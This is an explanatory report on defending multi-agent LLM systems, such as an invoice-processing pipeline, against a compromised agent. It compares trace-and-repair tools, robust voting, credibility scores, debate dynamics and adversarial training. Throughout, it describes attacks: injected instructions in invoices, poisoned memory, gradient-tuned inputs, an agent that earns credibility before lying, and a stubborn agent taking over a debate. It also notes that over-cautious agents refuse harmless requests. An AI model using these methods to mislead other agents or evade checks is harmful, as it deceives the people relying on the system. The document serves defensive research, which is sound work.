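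Replacement works well in these tests because all the agents do the same job. At the firm, a copy of the checker couldn't take over from the reader because it has neither the reader's instructions nor the invoice. The firm would need a standby reader, preferably on a different model, with its own credentials and access to the original invoices. Replacing the whole agent is still the right response to an attacker with white-box access, because new instructions or a clean memory would not fix altered weights.

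### Tracing the attack to its source

INFA-Guard repairs replies without establishing how the attack happened. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the attacker's path through the system and repairs it from the beginning.

PropGuard represents each agent in each round as a separate point, so the reader in round 1 and the reader in round 2 are different points. Links show which messages an agent used and how its earlier state influenced its next one. A small network gives every point a risk score based on the agent's response. A second model, the inspector, starts from the three riskiest points and follows the links. At each step, it chooses a point to add or stops. Yan and colleagues trained the inspector, a version of Qwen3.5-4B, on simulated attacks, rewarding it for finding the points the attack had reached and discouraging it from adding harmless ones.

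GPT-4o-mini then examines each selected point, including the messages, memory and tool outputs the agent had used, to determine whether it is harmful and where the harm came from. A harmful point counts as a source if no other harmful point led to it. PropGuard repairs only the sources, for example by deleting a false memory entry or running a tool again. It then reruns every later step that depended on them, in the original order.

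Suppose the reader writes a false discount into the supplier file, the analyst relies on it, and the coordinator approves the wrong amount. PropGuard would correct the file, then have the analyst and the coordinator redo their work. It wouldn't have to rewrite their replies, because honest agents should reach the right answer once their information is correct.

The table compares PropGuard with INFA-Guard on groups of randomly linked GPT-4o-mini agents. It shows the share of agents that still gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds.

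| Attack | No defence (INFA-Guard's tests) | INFA-Guard (INFA-Guard's tests) | No defence (PropGuard's tests) | INFA-Guard (PropGuard's tests) | PropGuard (PropGuard's tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% | 44.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Malicious prompts, exam questions | 41.0% | 15.0% | 44.3% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Tool attacks | 67.5% | 2.1% | 48.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
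| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 6.1% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

PropGuard did better than INFA-Guard in all four comparisons by its developers, Yan and colleagues. However, INFA-Guard got much better results in its own developers' tests, even though Yan and colleagues followed the same protocol. Against tool attacks and poisoned memory, INFA-Guard's original results were even better than PropGuard's. The two defences may therefore be closer than Yan and colleagues' tests suggest, and a third team would have to compare them to settle the question.

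Stronger evidence favors repair over cutting agents off. When Yan and colleagues had PropGuard remove suspicious parts instead of repairing them, the majority of agents resisted tool attacks in 86.7% of tasks, down from 96.7% with repair. With poisoned memory, the majority answered correctly in 85% of tasks, down from 93.3%. Only the response to suspicious parts changed, so better detection can't explain the difference.

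Following the links also helps when the agents with the highest risk scores are honest. In one example, the three highest scores belonged to honest agents that had repeated an attacker's claims. The inspector traced these claims back to every agent with a poisoned memory, but it also wrongly identified one honest agent as a source. Under tool attacks, 7.3% of agents failed with this inspector, compared with 18.7% with a simpler version that always moved to the riskiest neighbour.

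Training PropGuard's inspector took about ten hours on eight high-end data-centre processors (H100s) and required simulated attacks whose paths were fully known. PropGuard takes longer to run than lightweight graph monitors because it has to inspect the conversation and repeat part of it.

Neither defence has been tested against attackers who adapt to it or have white-box access. Like SAIGuard, both depend on records that an attacker could falsify if they run the reader's server. PropGuard's repairs also don't stop a compromised reader from sending another false reply.

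### Recovering after a payment

A system can't rerun a bank transfer as it can a discussion, so the firm would have to finish any tracing and repairs before the payer acts. Invoices are rarely due within the hour, so the firm could hold the day's payments and release them together after the checks. That would also give an employee time to contact a supplier about a suspicious change.

If the firm discovers the problem later, it has to work out what the reader influenced. Suppose an attacker has controlled the reader for 20 working days and the firm receives 30 invoices a day. The firm would have to reprocess 600 invoices with a clean reader, compare the results with what it paid, and correct the supplier file.

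The labels from information-flow control would make recovery much easier if they recorded which agent each entry came from as well as whether it was trusted. The firm could then find every entry that depended on the reader agent and restore the earlier version. Without that record, it would have to restore the whole file from before the attack and lose 20 days of legitimate changes. The backups and the log, like the confirmed account numbers, have to be stored where the reader agent can't write to them.

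## Can the honest agents outvote a compromised one?

Tracing and repair begin after an attack has had some effect. If several agents do the same job, the firm may be able to discard a false answer without finding out which agent is compromised.

Computer scientists call this the Byzantine problem, after a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. A compromised agent may give any answer, collude with other compromised agents, and behave well until lying is useful. Suppose *n* agents vote and at most *f* of them are compromised. If all the honest agents give the same answer, that answer wins whenever *n* is at least 2*f* + 1, because the *n* − *f* honest votes outnumber the *f* false ones. Ten agents can therefore tolerate up to four compromised ones.

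Majority voting works when agents vote to pay or hold, but not when they write free text. Suppose ten agents summarise the payment terms of a contract. The eight honest agents will probably each word their summary differently, while the two compromised agents can send identical ones. A program that counts identical answers would then choose the false summary, because it would have two votes and each honest summary would have one.

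Numbers are easier to combine than sentences, which have no natural order and therefore no median. If eight agents report an amount of 4,200 euros and two report a million, the average is 203,360 euros, but the median is still 4,200.

### Rules that rely on a reader

The simplest method is for the coordinator's model to read all the answers and summarise them. Other methods score the answers and pick the highest-scoring one. CP-WBFT, for example, uses confidence as the score. In one version the agents state their own confidence, which a compromised agent can exaggerate. In another, a separately trained model estimates it.

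DecentLLMs has several evaluator models rate each answer on several criteria. It combines their ratings *x*₁ to *x*ₖ with a geometric median, the point *g* that minimises the total distance

Σ ‖*x*ⱼ − *g*‖.

If three of five evaluators give an answer the same ratings, the geometric median equals those ratings, whatever the other two do. This protects the group from a minority of bad evaluators, but it doesn't help if a well-written false answer impresses all the honest evaluators.

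In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang and colleagues tested these rules with ReMA, the attack that led a summarising coordinator to a wrong answer in 61% of news tasks. They used 500 tasks, 100 each from education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each system had four groups of ten agents, one group per role. The attacker had white-box access to the two compromised agents, both in the same group. Depending on the test, the attacker also knew the honest agents' answers, the aggregation rule, the coordinator's model, or some combination of these.

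An attacker who knew all three succeeded in up to 100% of tasks against the existing rules. The results for DecentLLMs show which knowledge helped most. The table gives averages over the five fields.

| What the attacker knows | Wrong final answer | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 50% | 46% |
| Honest answers and coordinator's model | 52% | 50% |
| Rule and coordinator's model | 87% | 78% |
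| All three | 92% | 83% |

Knowing the rule helped the attacker far more than seeing the honest answers. But keeping the rule secret would give the firm only limited protection, since the attack still succeeded half the time when the attacker didn't know it. An attack prepared against one rule can also work against a similar one. When the attacker rehearsed against a rule that discards suspected prompt injections before summarising, the attack succeeded in 92% of cases against plain summarising.

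Wang and colleagues also tried three older attacks that don't revise their answers after private trials. These led DecentLLMs to a wrong answer in only 5% to 15% of tasks. A team that tested the rule only against those attacks might have considered it fairly safe.

ReMA needs time because it tries 116 pairs of malicious answers for each subtask, with Wang and colleagues' settings, and can't start until the attacker knows the subtask. A short deadline might weaken it, although they didn't test this. But invoices are so predictable that an attacker could do much of this work in advance.

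### Picking the answer with the closest neighbours

Wang and colleagues' own rule, SecMAS, involves no judgement about how convincing an answer is. An embedding model turns each of the group's *m* answers into a vector *e*, and a program calculates the similarity of every pair. It then scores each answer by adding up its similarities to its *m* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, the answers most like it:

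*S*ᵢ = Σ sim(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ), summed over the nearest neighbours *j*.

The group adopts the answer with the highest score. The method comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a model together and send their changes to a server as lists of numbers.

With ten agents and up to two attackers, each answer has six neighbours. Suppose the eight honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, while the two false answers are identical (similarity 1) but have a similarity of only 0.6 to the honest ones. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A false answer scores 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.0, because five of its six neighbours are honest answers. To win, the attacker would need false answers with a similarity of more than 0.88 to the honest ones.

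Leaving the least similar answers out of each score prevents attackers from dragging down the scores of honest answers. An honest answer's score omits the *f* + 1 answers least similar to it, and at least one of these must be honest because at most *f* are malicious. Every answer that counts towards the score, even a malicious one, is therefore at least as similar to the scored answer as the omitted honest one is.

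### What the guarantee is worth

Wang and colleagues prove that SecMAS can't choose an answer much worse than the honest ones. Suppose every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − *ε* to the right answer. The chosen answer's similarity is then above 1 − *C*²*ε*, where

*C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2)/(*m* − 2*f* − 1)).

The proof treats √(1 − sim) as a distance. For ten agents and two attackers, it works as follows:

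1. Every honest answer is within √*ε* of the right answer, so two honest answers are within 2√*ε* of each other. Their similarity is above 1 − 4*ε*.
2. An honest answer therefore scores more than 6(1 − 4*ε*), and a false answer has to score at least as much to win.
3. At most one of the false answer's six neighbours is an accomplice, and that one adds at most 1. The other five are honest, and their average similarity to the false answer must be above 1 − 4.8*ε*.
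4. At least one honest answer is therefore within 2.19√*ε* of the false one. Adding that honest answer's own distance of √*ε* from the right answer gives 3.19√*ε*.

So *C* is about 3.19, and the chosen answer may fall short by about ten times as much as the worst honest one. If the firm doesn't know how many attackers to expect, Wang and colleagues suggest setting *f* to *m*/2 − 1, which is four for a group of ten. *C* then rises to 5, and the possible loss rises to 25*ε*.

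| Similarity of every honest answer to the right one | Guaranteed for the chosen answer, *f* = 2 | Guaranteed for the chosen answer, *f* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | −0.25 |
| 0.90 | −0.02 | Nothing |
| 0.78 | Nothing | Nothing |

Similarity can't be lower than −1, so a bound below that guarantees nothing. Honest answers have to be extremely close to the right one for the guarantee to be much use. Without an attack, the final answers in Wang and colleagues' tests had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the reference answers. The group's answers to individual subtasks may have been closer, but if they weren't, the theorem guaranteed no protection.

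The guarantee is also only probabilistic. Wang and colleagues assume that an honest answer falls short by *ε* or more with a probability below exp(−*ε*²/2*σ*²), where *σ* measures how scattered the answers are. For ten agents, the chance that the guarantee fails is then below 10 exp(−*ε*²/2*σ*²). To keep this bound below 5% with *ε* = 0.05, *σ* can be at most about 0.015, which means at least half of the honest answers would have a similarity of 0.98 or more. The bound covers a single subtask, so the risk of failure grows when a task has several.

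Another theorem limits how close the chosen answer can come to the one the attacker wants, but it doesn't protect against a false answer that resembles the right one. Even if every honest answer has a similarity of 0.99 to the right answer, the theorem doesn't rule out a false answer whose similarity is above about 0.90.

### Attackers who know SecMAS

SecMAS did far better in the experiments than guaranteed. Wang and colleagues adapted the ReMA attack to SecMAS and let the attacker know the honest agents' answers and the coordinator's model. The attack still led to a wrong answer in at most 2% of the tasks in any field, and never to the attacker's chosen answer. Its success rate also remained very low when three of the ten agents were malicious. Without an attack, SecMAS's answers were about as close to the reference answers as those of the other rules.

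A likely reason is that SecMAS uses an embedding model, which only measures how close each answer is to the others, so arguing well for a false answer does not help the attacker. A coordinator that summarises the answers may accept a false one if it is well argued.

However, ReMA probably didn't search hard enough for answers that would fool SecMAS. In its private trials, it scored results higher the further they were from the truth, and the answers chosen for the targeted attacks also had to differ substantially from the truth. An attacker facing a similarity rule would do better with the smallest change that still causes harm. ReMA also doesn't use gradients, but an attacker could use them to calculate how changes in wording move an answer's vector, because SecMAS's embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, has public weights. Wang and colleagues didn't test such an attacker.

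The tasks may also have been unusually favourable. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them and their reference answers, and Wang and colleagues kept only those whose answers Claude Opus 5 had confirmed. Without an attack, the systems with SecMAS got none wrong. Honest agents presumably agree less on harder questions, and Wang and colleagues concede that a stronger adaptive attack might succeed where honest answers vary a lot in quality.

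One result suggests that the answers were already too varied for the guarantee to apply. When two agents were malicious but SecMAS allowed for only one, ReMA succeeded again. The proof can be extended to this case because each honest answer has seven neighbours and there are exactly seven other honest answers. *C* would be 3.16, slightly better than before, so the attack should have failed here too if the honest answers had been close enough together. Perhaps each honest answer scored lower because its score had to include the least similar of the other honest answers, which could be left out when only six neighbours were needed. SecMAS's success may therefore depend more on such details than on the theorem.

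### When the majority can't help

SecMAS needs several agents for each role, and the firm has only one reader. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ReMA always succeeded against a group of one. To tolerate a single attacker, the firm would need at least four readers, because a group of three leaves no neighbours to count. The analyst and the checker can't serve as extra readers because they never see the invoice. Using ten agents in each of four roles, as in the experiments, would require 40 agents plus a coordinator.

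Even ten readers wouldn't help against a forged invoice, because SecMAS would choose the false account number that all the honest ones had copied.

An attacker can also create a false majority if an input tuned on one model misleads every agent running on that model, as in the M-Spoiler experiments. When each agent's model is drawn at random from six, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, a given model has about a 22% chance of running at least three agents in a group of ten. A single tuned input could therefore easily mislead more agents than the two attackers that SecMAS allowed for. The firm could avoid this by running two agents on each of five models. Wang and colleagues found that drawing from a larger pool of models made ReMA less effective, though they tested this with the usual attack by two malicious agents, not with tuned inputs.

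Similarity is also a poor substitute for correctness when a single detail matters, because changing an account number barely changes the embedding. The graph monitors have the same problem. If the honest readers word their reports differently from one another, a false report in the most typical wording could well score higher than any of theirs.

For invoices, the firm can avoid this problem by counting exact values. Three readers running on different models could each enter the amount, date and supplier in a fixed format, and a program could accept any value that at least two of them agree on. One compromised reader could not win the vote, and clever wording would not help it. If all three disagreed, the firm would hold the payment. SecMAS is better suited to answers that don't fit into fields, such as a summary of a contract.

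### Credibility earned over time

A group that works together for months also has a record of past answers. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, use it to decide how much weight each agent deserves. Every agent has a credibility score *c* between 0 and 1, which might start at 0.5. After each question, the group receives a reward *r* between −1 for a misleading answer and 1 for a good one. The score then changes to

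*c*(new) = *c*(1 + *ηkr*),

where *k* is the agent's contribution to the answer and *η* is the learning rate. The system can use the scores to calculate a weighted average of the answers' vectors and pick the nearest answer. Alternatively, it can give the scores to a trusted coordinator that combines the answers.

If *η* is 0.2 and an agent's contribution is 0.5, each bad group answer lowers that agent's score by 10%, so it takes seven to halve the score.

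When agents don't communicate, Ebrahimi and colleagues measure each agent's contribution with the Shapley value, which is the average change in reward when the agent joins, taken over all the orders in which the group could form. When agents do communicate, a language model estimates the contributions from the transcript. Using Shapley values exactly as defined causes a problem in the formula. A malicious agent makes the answer worse, so its *k* is negative. If the group's answer is bad, *r* is negative too, and the product raises the malicious agent's score. The method makes sense only if *k* measures how much influence an agent had, whether good or bad.

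Ebrahimi and colleagues tested groups of five agents running on small open models. In each group, three agents were prompted to introduce subtle errors, so the honest agents were in the minority. On school mathematics, credibility scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% with Qwen2.5-7B when the agents were linked at random. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 23% to 43% in a chain ordered by credibility. They claim gains for every model and benchmark, but one of their results is a loss of seven percentage points, with Mistral-7B on open-ended research questions.

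An honest minority can't win on votes alone, so it needs extra information. In these tests, that information came from GPT-4o mini, which scored the group's final answers. The firm would need a judge who knows whether a payment was correct, but a supplier might not complain about a missing payment for weeks. A judge who could tell immediately would be more useful checking payments before they go out.

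An attacker can also build up an agent's credibility score before having it lie. With the numbers above, eight good answers would raise a compromised reader's score from 0.5 to the maximum. The attacker could then have it lie for the first time about the largest invoice of the year.

### One stubborn agent in a debate

In Wang and colleagues' systems, the agents in a group answer independently. If agents discuss a question first, a compromised agent can change the honest agents' answers before the vote.

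Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe such debates with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to explain how people influence one another. Agent *i* starts with an opinion *s*ᵢ, such as the probability that the firm should pay. After each round, its current opinion *b*ᵢ becomes

*b*ᵢ(new) = *γs*ᵢ + (1 − *γ*)[*αb*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ].

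Here *γ* is the agent's attachment to its initial opinion, *α* is its resistance to changing its current one, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its attention it gives to agent *j*.

If the honest agents have no attachment to their initial opinions (*γ* = 0), a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually wins over everyone connected to it, even without a good reputation or much attention. Suppose the honest agents start at 0, the attacker stays at 1, everyone pays equal attention to everyone else, and *α* is 0.5. In a group of four, the gap between the honest agents and the attacker shrinks by a sixth every round, so the honest agents are more than halfway to the attacker's opinion after four rounds. In a group of ten, getting that far takes 13 rounds. Adding agents only delays the takeover, but most debates end long before round 13.

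This may help explain why M-Spoiler's known agent could win debates with poor arguments.

Some attachment to the initial opinion prevents a complete takeover. An honest agent then settles on a mixture of its own initial opinion and its peers' opinions. The peers' weight in this mixture is

*ψ* = (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*)/(1 − *α* + *γα*).

With *γ* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.5, for example, *ψ* is about 0.82. The table applies Abedini and colleagues' formulas to one attacker whose opinion never changes. It shows the attacker's share of the group's average final opinion if each agent divides its attention equally among the agents it can hear.

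| Attacker's position | 4 agents, *ψ* = 0.8 | 10 agents, *ψ* = 0.8 | 4 agents, *ψ* = 0.5 | 10 agents, *ψ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 85% | 82% | 63% | 55% |
| Fully connected network | 68% | 38% | 44% | 19% |
| Edge of a star | 55% | 25% | 35% | 14% |

If all agents had equal influence, each would have 25% of the influence in a group of four and 10% in a group of ten. Larger groups reduce the attacker's share a lot, except when the attacker is at the centre and every other agent receives messages only from the attacker. A compromised coordinator would be in that position.

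Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matched real debates between language models from several families, in both star and fully connected networks. Opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds. The attackers didn't know the topology or the other agents' prompts. They were only prompted to be persuasive and stubborn, so these results don't cover gradient-tuned messages.

Several defences follow from the model, but adding agents raises costs, and making the honest ones more stubborn makes it harder for them to agree. Abedini and colleagues therefore propose adaptive trust, which reduces the attention that honest agents give to a suspected attacker during the debate. They report that it limited takeovers without harming cooperation, and that it worked against adaptive attackers if the model's parameters were well chosen.

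Their formulas indicate that in a fully connected group of ten with *ψ* = 0.8, reducing the attention on the attacker from 11% to 1% lowers the attacker's share from 38% to about 13%. Of that 13%, 10 percentage points come from including the attacker's own opinion in the average. The same defence does nothing against an attacker at the centre of a star, because the other agents have nobody else to listen to. And if the honest agents have no attachment to their initial opinions, even 1% of their attention eventually lets the attacker take over, so the debate also has to be short.

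Adaptive trust depends on correctly identifying the compromised agent. An agent's refusal to change its position would be a poor sign of an attack on its own. The firm's checker should keep voting to hold a payment that breaks company policy, even when the other specialists disagree. If the other agents trusted it less for that, the defence would help the attacker.

The firm can avoid much of this risk by recording each agent's verdict before any discussion. If three agents report independently, a compromised one has only one vote and can't sway the others by persisting in a debate.

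## Can agents be trained to resist a compromised colleague?

Recording each verdict before any discussion protects the vote but doesn't make the agents harder to mislead. In robustness training, developers try to do that by attacking a model while they train it and adjusting its weights until the attacks stop working.

For the firm, this training could have three separate aims:

- making the reader resist a tuned invoice
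- making the analyst and the checker resist misleading messages from a compromised reader
- keeping the reader's behaviour safe after somebody has altered its weights.

Success at one aim doesn't imply success at another. A reader that ignores every hidden instruction offers no protection once an attacker writes its messages for it, and a sceptical checker doesn't stop a tuned invoice from misleading the reader. The firm can train only the reader, because it doesn't have the other agents' weights. For those agents, it depends on the training the commercial providers have done.

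### Training against the worst input

Adversarial training treats the problem as a contest between an attacker and the model. Developers look for weights *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of the average of [max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)].

Here *x* is an input such as an invoice, *y* is the right response, *L* measures the model's error, and *S* is the set of changes *δ* that the attacker may make. During training, the developers alternate between searching for the change that raises the error most and adjusting the weights to lower the error on the changed input.

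Developers train agents against the worst string their search finds, but a worse one may exist because the search can't cover every string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

An attacker who has the weights can also search again after training ends, when the weights no longer change. Developers have to repeat their search for each of thousands of training examples, while an attacker can use the same computing power on a single invoice and try changes outside *S*. Training therefore makes attacks harder but does not guarantee that they will fail.

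How much the training helps depends on who has the trained weights. If the firm trains its own reader and keeps the weights private, an attacker who downloads the original model has only an approximation of the reader, and a string tuned on that model has to transfer to the reader. If the firm downloads a model that somebody else has already trained, the attacker can download it too.

### Training on activations

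Searching through strings is slow, so some developers change the model's activations instead. Because activations are continuous, developers can use gradients directly to choose a vector *δ* of limited length that causes as much harm as possible. They add *δ* to the activations and train the model to respond safely anyway. But the training covers only changes up to the chosen length.

Training agents to resist a compromised colleague could be useful when they exchange KV caches, where an attacker can alter the cached values directly. Brito and Baquero attacked an ordinary Qwen3-4B, so their results don't show whether a coordinator trained this way would have resisted.

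Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, make a bad internal state useless for producing harmful text, rather than teaching the model to recover from it. For harmful text, training minimises max(0, sim(*h*₀, *h*)), where *h*₀ is the original model's activation and *h* is the new one, so the new activation ends up pointing in an unrelated direction. For ordinary text, training minimises the distance between the two activations, which preserves the model's abilities.

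Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, including circuit breakers, which had looked promising because they don't depend on the wording of an attack. Circuit breakers also target harmful content, which an instruction to pay the wrong account doesn't contain.

### Preference training against injected instructions

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained models to ignore instructions hidden in the data they process. Their method has four steps:

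1. Software puts trusted instructions and untrusted data into separate, labelled parts of the model's input, and text in the data can't open a new trusted part.
2. The developers take an ordinary exercise, such as writing a recipe for the dish named in the data, and insert an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga.
3. The original model answers the exercise without the insertion, which gives the preferred response *y*₊. It also answers the inserted instruction alone, which gives the rejected response *y*₋.
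4. Training minimises −log *σ*(*β* log[*p*(*y*₊)/*p*₀(*y*₊)] − *β* log[*p*(*y*₋)/*p*₀(*y*₋)]).

Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives a particular response when the input contains the insertion, *p*₀ is the same probability for the original model, *σ*(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and *β* controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is 0.69. If *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

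SecAlign, an earlier version of Meta-SecAlign, trained models on data where the inserted instruction always came at the end. The models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it was the user's. On the AgentDojo office tasks, a SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B completed 6% of tasks, compared with 60% for the original model. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the insertions at the beginning, and its version completed 85%. Chen and colleagues can't fully explain why it beat the original. Other models lost one or two percentage points.

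Training the model on its own answers also helped. Attacks on another benchmark, InjecAgent, succeeded in 0.5% of cases when the model had written the training responses itself, compared with 28.5% when GPT-5 had written them. A likely reason is that a model trained on its own responses doesn't have to learn another model's style along with the security rule.

The training worked very well against attacks that used no gradients. On a set of general instructions, it cut their success rate against the 70B model from 95.7% to 0.5%. Chen and colleagues then used the trained weights to attack the models with GCG on the same set.

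| Training | Success of GCG, Llama-3.1-8B | Success of GCG, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 98.1% |
| SecAlign | 28.8% | 53.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 20.7% | 47.1% |

Training did make gradient attacks harder, but 20.7% is still a high success rate for an attacker with a private copy. If attempts succeeded independently, five different hidden instructions would give a 69% chance of at least one success, and the attacker could send only the one that worked. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against the same defence with a stronger attack than GCG. Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection isn't solved, and report that a recent attack through images succeeded against a Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B, which matters if the firm's reader processes scanned invoices.

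### Which messages count as data?

The same training could help the coordinator resist a compromised reader, but only if the software puts the reader's messages in the part for untrusted data rather than with the trusted instructions. The specialists, however, get their subtasks from the coordinator's messages and would ignore those subtasks if they treated the messages as data. The firm would therefore have to treat instructions from the coordinator as trusted and reports to it as data, which means a compromised coordinator could still instruct all the other agents.

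Chen and colleagues assume that the system always knows which text to trust. They haven't tested attacks that use several untrusted messages with instructions that reinforce each other. A coordinator would face such an attack if the reader had already misled the analyst and the checker. A false account number would also get past their defense, because it contains no instruction.

### An attacker that learns during training

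Meta-SecAlign uses simple, fixed insertions. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending agent together, both starting from Qwen3-8B. The attacker first learned from about 10,000 adversarial and 10,000 harmless examples. During joint training, it wrote complete tasks, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results. The defender attempted each task several times over multiple rounds of tool use.

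A judge model gave each of the defender's attempts +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate work. For example, if an invoice contains an instruction to send the supplier file to an outsider, a defender that extracts the invoice and ignores the instruction gets 2. A defender that refuses the whole invoice gets 0, which discourages blanket refusal, and one that sends the file and does no useful work gets −2. The attacker's reward is the defender's average score with the sign reversed, so attempts scoring 2, 2, 0 and −2 give the attacker −0.5.

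The defender learns by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task, so it would learn nothing if every attempt scored −2, even though the attacker would get the highest reward. Wang and colleagues therefore gave more weight to tasks on which the defender's scores varied. The table compares the result with training against a fixed attacker. The figures are attack success rates, except for AgentHarm, which uses a harm score.

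| Benchmark | Original model | Fixed attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentHarm | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |

Training against the learning attacker clearly helped on three benchmarks but made almost no difference on AgentDojo, which tests instructions hidden in content and so is closest to the tampered-invoice case. The defender's general abilities didn't suffer. Its score on planning tasks rose from 30% to 44%, and its function-calling accuracy stayed at 66%.

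The attacker improved as well. On 100 starting points that neither model had trained on, the final attacker succeeded in 92.6% of cases against the original model and 49.8% against the final defender. This attacker stopped training when the defender did, but somebody who downloaded the defender could keep training an attacker against it. The attacks also transferred to GPT-5, which was not used in the training. The success rate against it rose from 12.3% with the initial attacker to 22.5% with the final one.

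AgentSafeEvo defends a single agent. Its attacker generates text and doesn't tune it with gradients, and Wang and colleagues leave groups to future work.

### Training the colleagues

In *Evo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three agents in a chain, where one analyses a problem, one solves it and one verifies the answer. During training, the researchers inserted an attack prompt into the responses of a randomly chosen agent and every agent after it. They altered and recombined a pool of these prompts and kept the ones that worked best. The group received a reward of 1 for a safe final answer and 0.5 more for a correct one.

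One of their tests comes close to the firm's problem. An agent that had already given a harmful response went first, and three other agents decided in turn whether to agree. On harmful requests with images from the HarmBench benchmark, training lowered the attack success rate from 69% to 48% for agents with 1.5 billion parameters and from 76% to 68% for agents with 3 billion. Agents from the same model family with 7 billion parameters had a lower rate, 36%, without this training.

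Evo-MARL also gives all three agents the same weights, so an attacker with white-box access to one would have white-box access to all of them. M-Spoiler exploited this arrangement most easily.

The same team, Pan, Zhang and colleagues, changed this in *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025). Each agent has its own weights, and the attackers are models that learn along with the defenders. Each defender's update depends on its advantage, which is its own reward minus the average reward of all defenders in that episode. If three defenders receive rewards of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, the average is 1, so the first two agents' behaviour becomes more likely and the third's less likely. Taken literally, the formula means that if an attack fools all three agents equally, every advantage is zero and none of them learns from it.

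In the test closest to a compromised colleague, the researchers gave one of three agents a malicious profile. The table shows the results for agents with 7 billion parameters. "Misbehaving agents" is the share of agents that did something unsafe at any point. The guard is a separate agent that checks and corrects messages.

| Layout | Harmful final answers: untrained | With a guard | Trained | Misbehaving agents: untrained | With a guard | Trained |
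|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 21.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 40.4% | 2.7% | 19.1% |
| Tree | 16.8% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 24.4% |
| Fully connected | 33.7% | 3.0% | 0% | 43.1% | 17.8% | 2.6% |

The trained groups gave the fewest harmful answers, but the guard came close. Judging from the percentages, there were about 101 test cases, so the trained group and the guard differed by only one case in the chain.

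It is also unclear how much of the gain came from colleagues resisting. In the fully connected groups, 2.6% of agents counted as misbehaving. If the agent with the malicious profile had always misbehaved, the share would have been at least a third, unless the researchers excluded that agent from the count. The training therefore probably made the agent ignore its own malicious profile. An attacker who writes the agent's messages directly would bypass that protection.

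Inserting malicious text into the messages between agents tests the colleagues more directly. In fully connected groups working on mathematics problems, training reduced harmful final answers from 33.3% to 3.3%, but 45.2% of the agents still misbehaved at some point. Pan and colleagues say they kept this share below 35% in all settings, but their results go up to 50.4%. Even a brief lapse by the payer could harm the firm.

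Training agents as a group seems to work better than training them individually, which left them about 12% less robust against the malicious profile. GPT-4o-mini, without any of this training, did about as well as the trained groups in most tests, so a firm with access to a stronger model might gain little from the training. The researchers tested AdvEvo-MARL only with text attacks, but some attacks on Evo-MARL also contained images. Neither study used gradients to tune inputs against the trained agents.

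### Instructions and false memories

A firm that can't train its agents can still try prompting them to be more suspicious. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. After the agents had begun their normal work, one received a malicious instruction designed to spread through the group until the agent controlling the lab's robot caused an explosion. The researchers ran each of 12 such instructions three times for every combination of defence and model, using five OpenAI models released by 2024.

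Two of the defences added safety instructions to every agent's system prompt. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop malicious instructions from spreading. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of having refused a different malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address. In the active version, the agent also remembered warning its colleagues.

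Peigné and colleagues measured cooperation separately, by giving individual agents unusual but harmless instructions and counting how many they followed.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive false memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active false memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

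The safety instructions made agents much less cooperative, while the false memories did not reduce cooperation on average. With one version of GPT-4o, passive instructions prevented every explosion but reduced the share of harmless instructions followed from 92% to 26%. False memories may preserve cooperation better because an example of a refusal shows an agent what a malicious request looks like, whereas a general warning makes it suspicious of anything unusual. An invoice checker given such a warning might hold every invoice from a new supplier.

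Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With GPT-3.5, explosions were more common with safety instructions than without them, and with GPT-4o-mini, the passive memory made no difference. The active memory's lead over the active instructions is four runs out of 180, so it could be chance. Following odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, because it doesn't show how well the group does its work.

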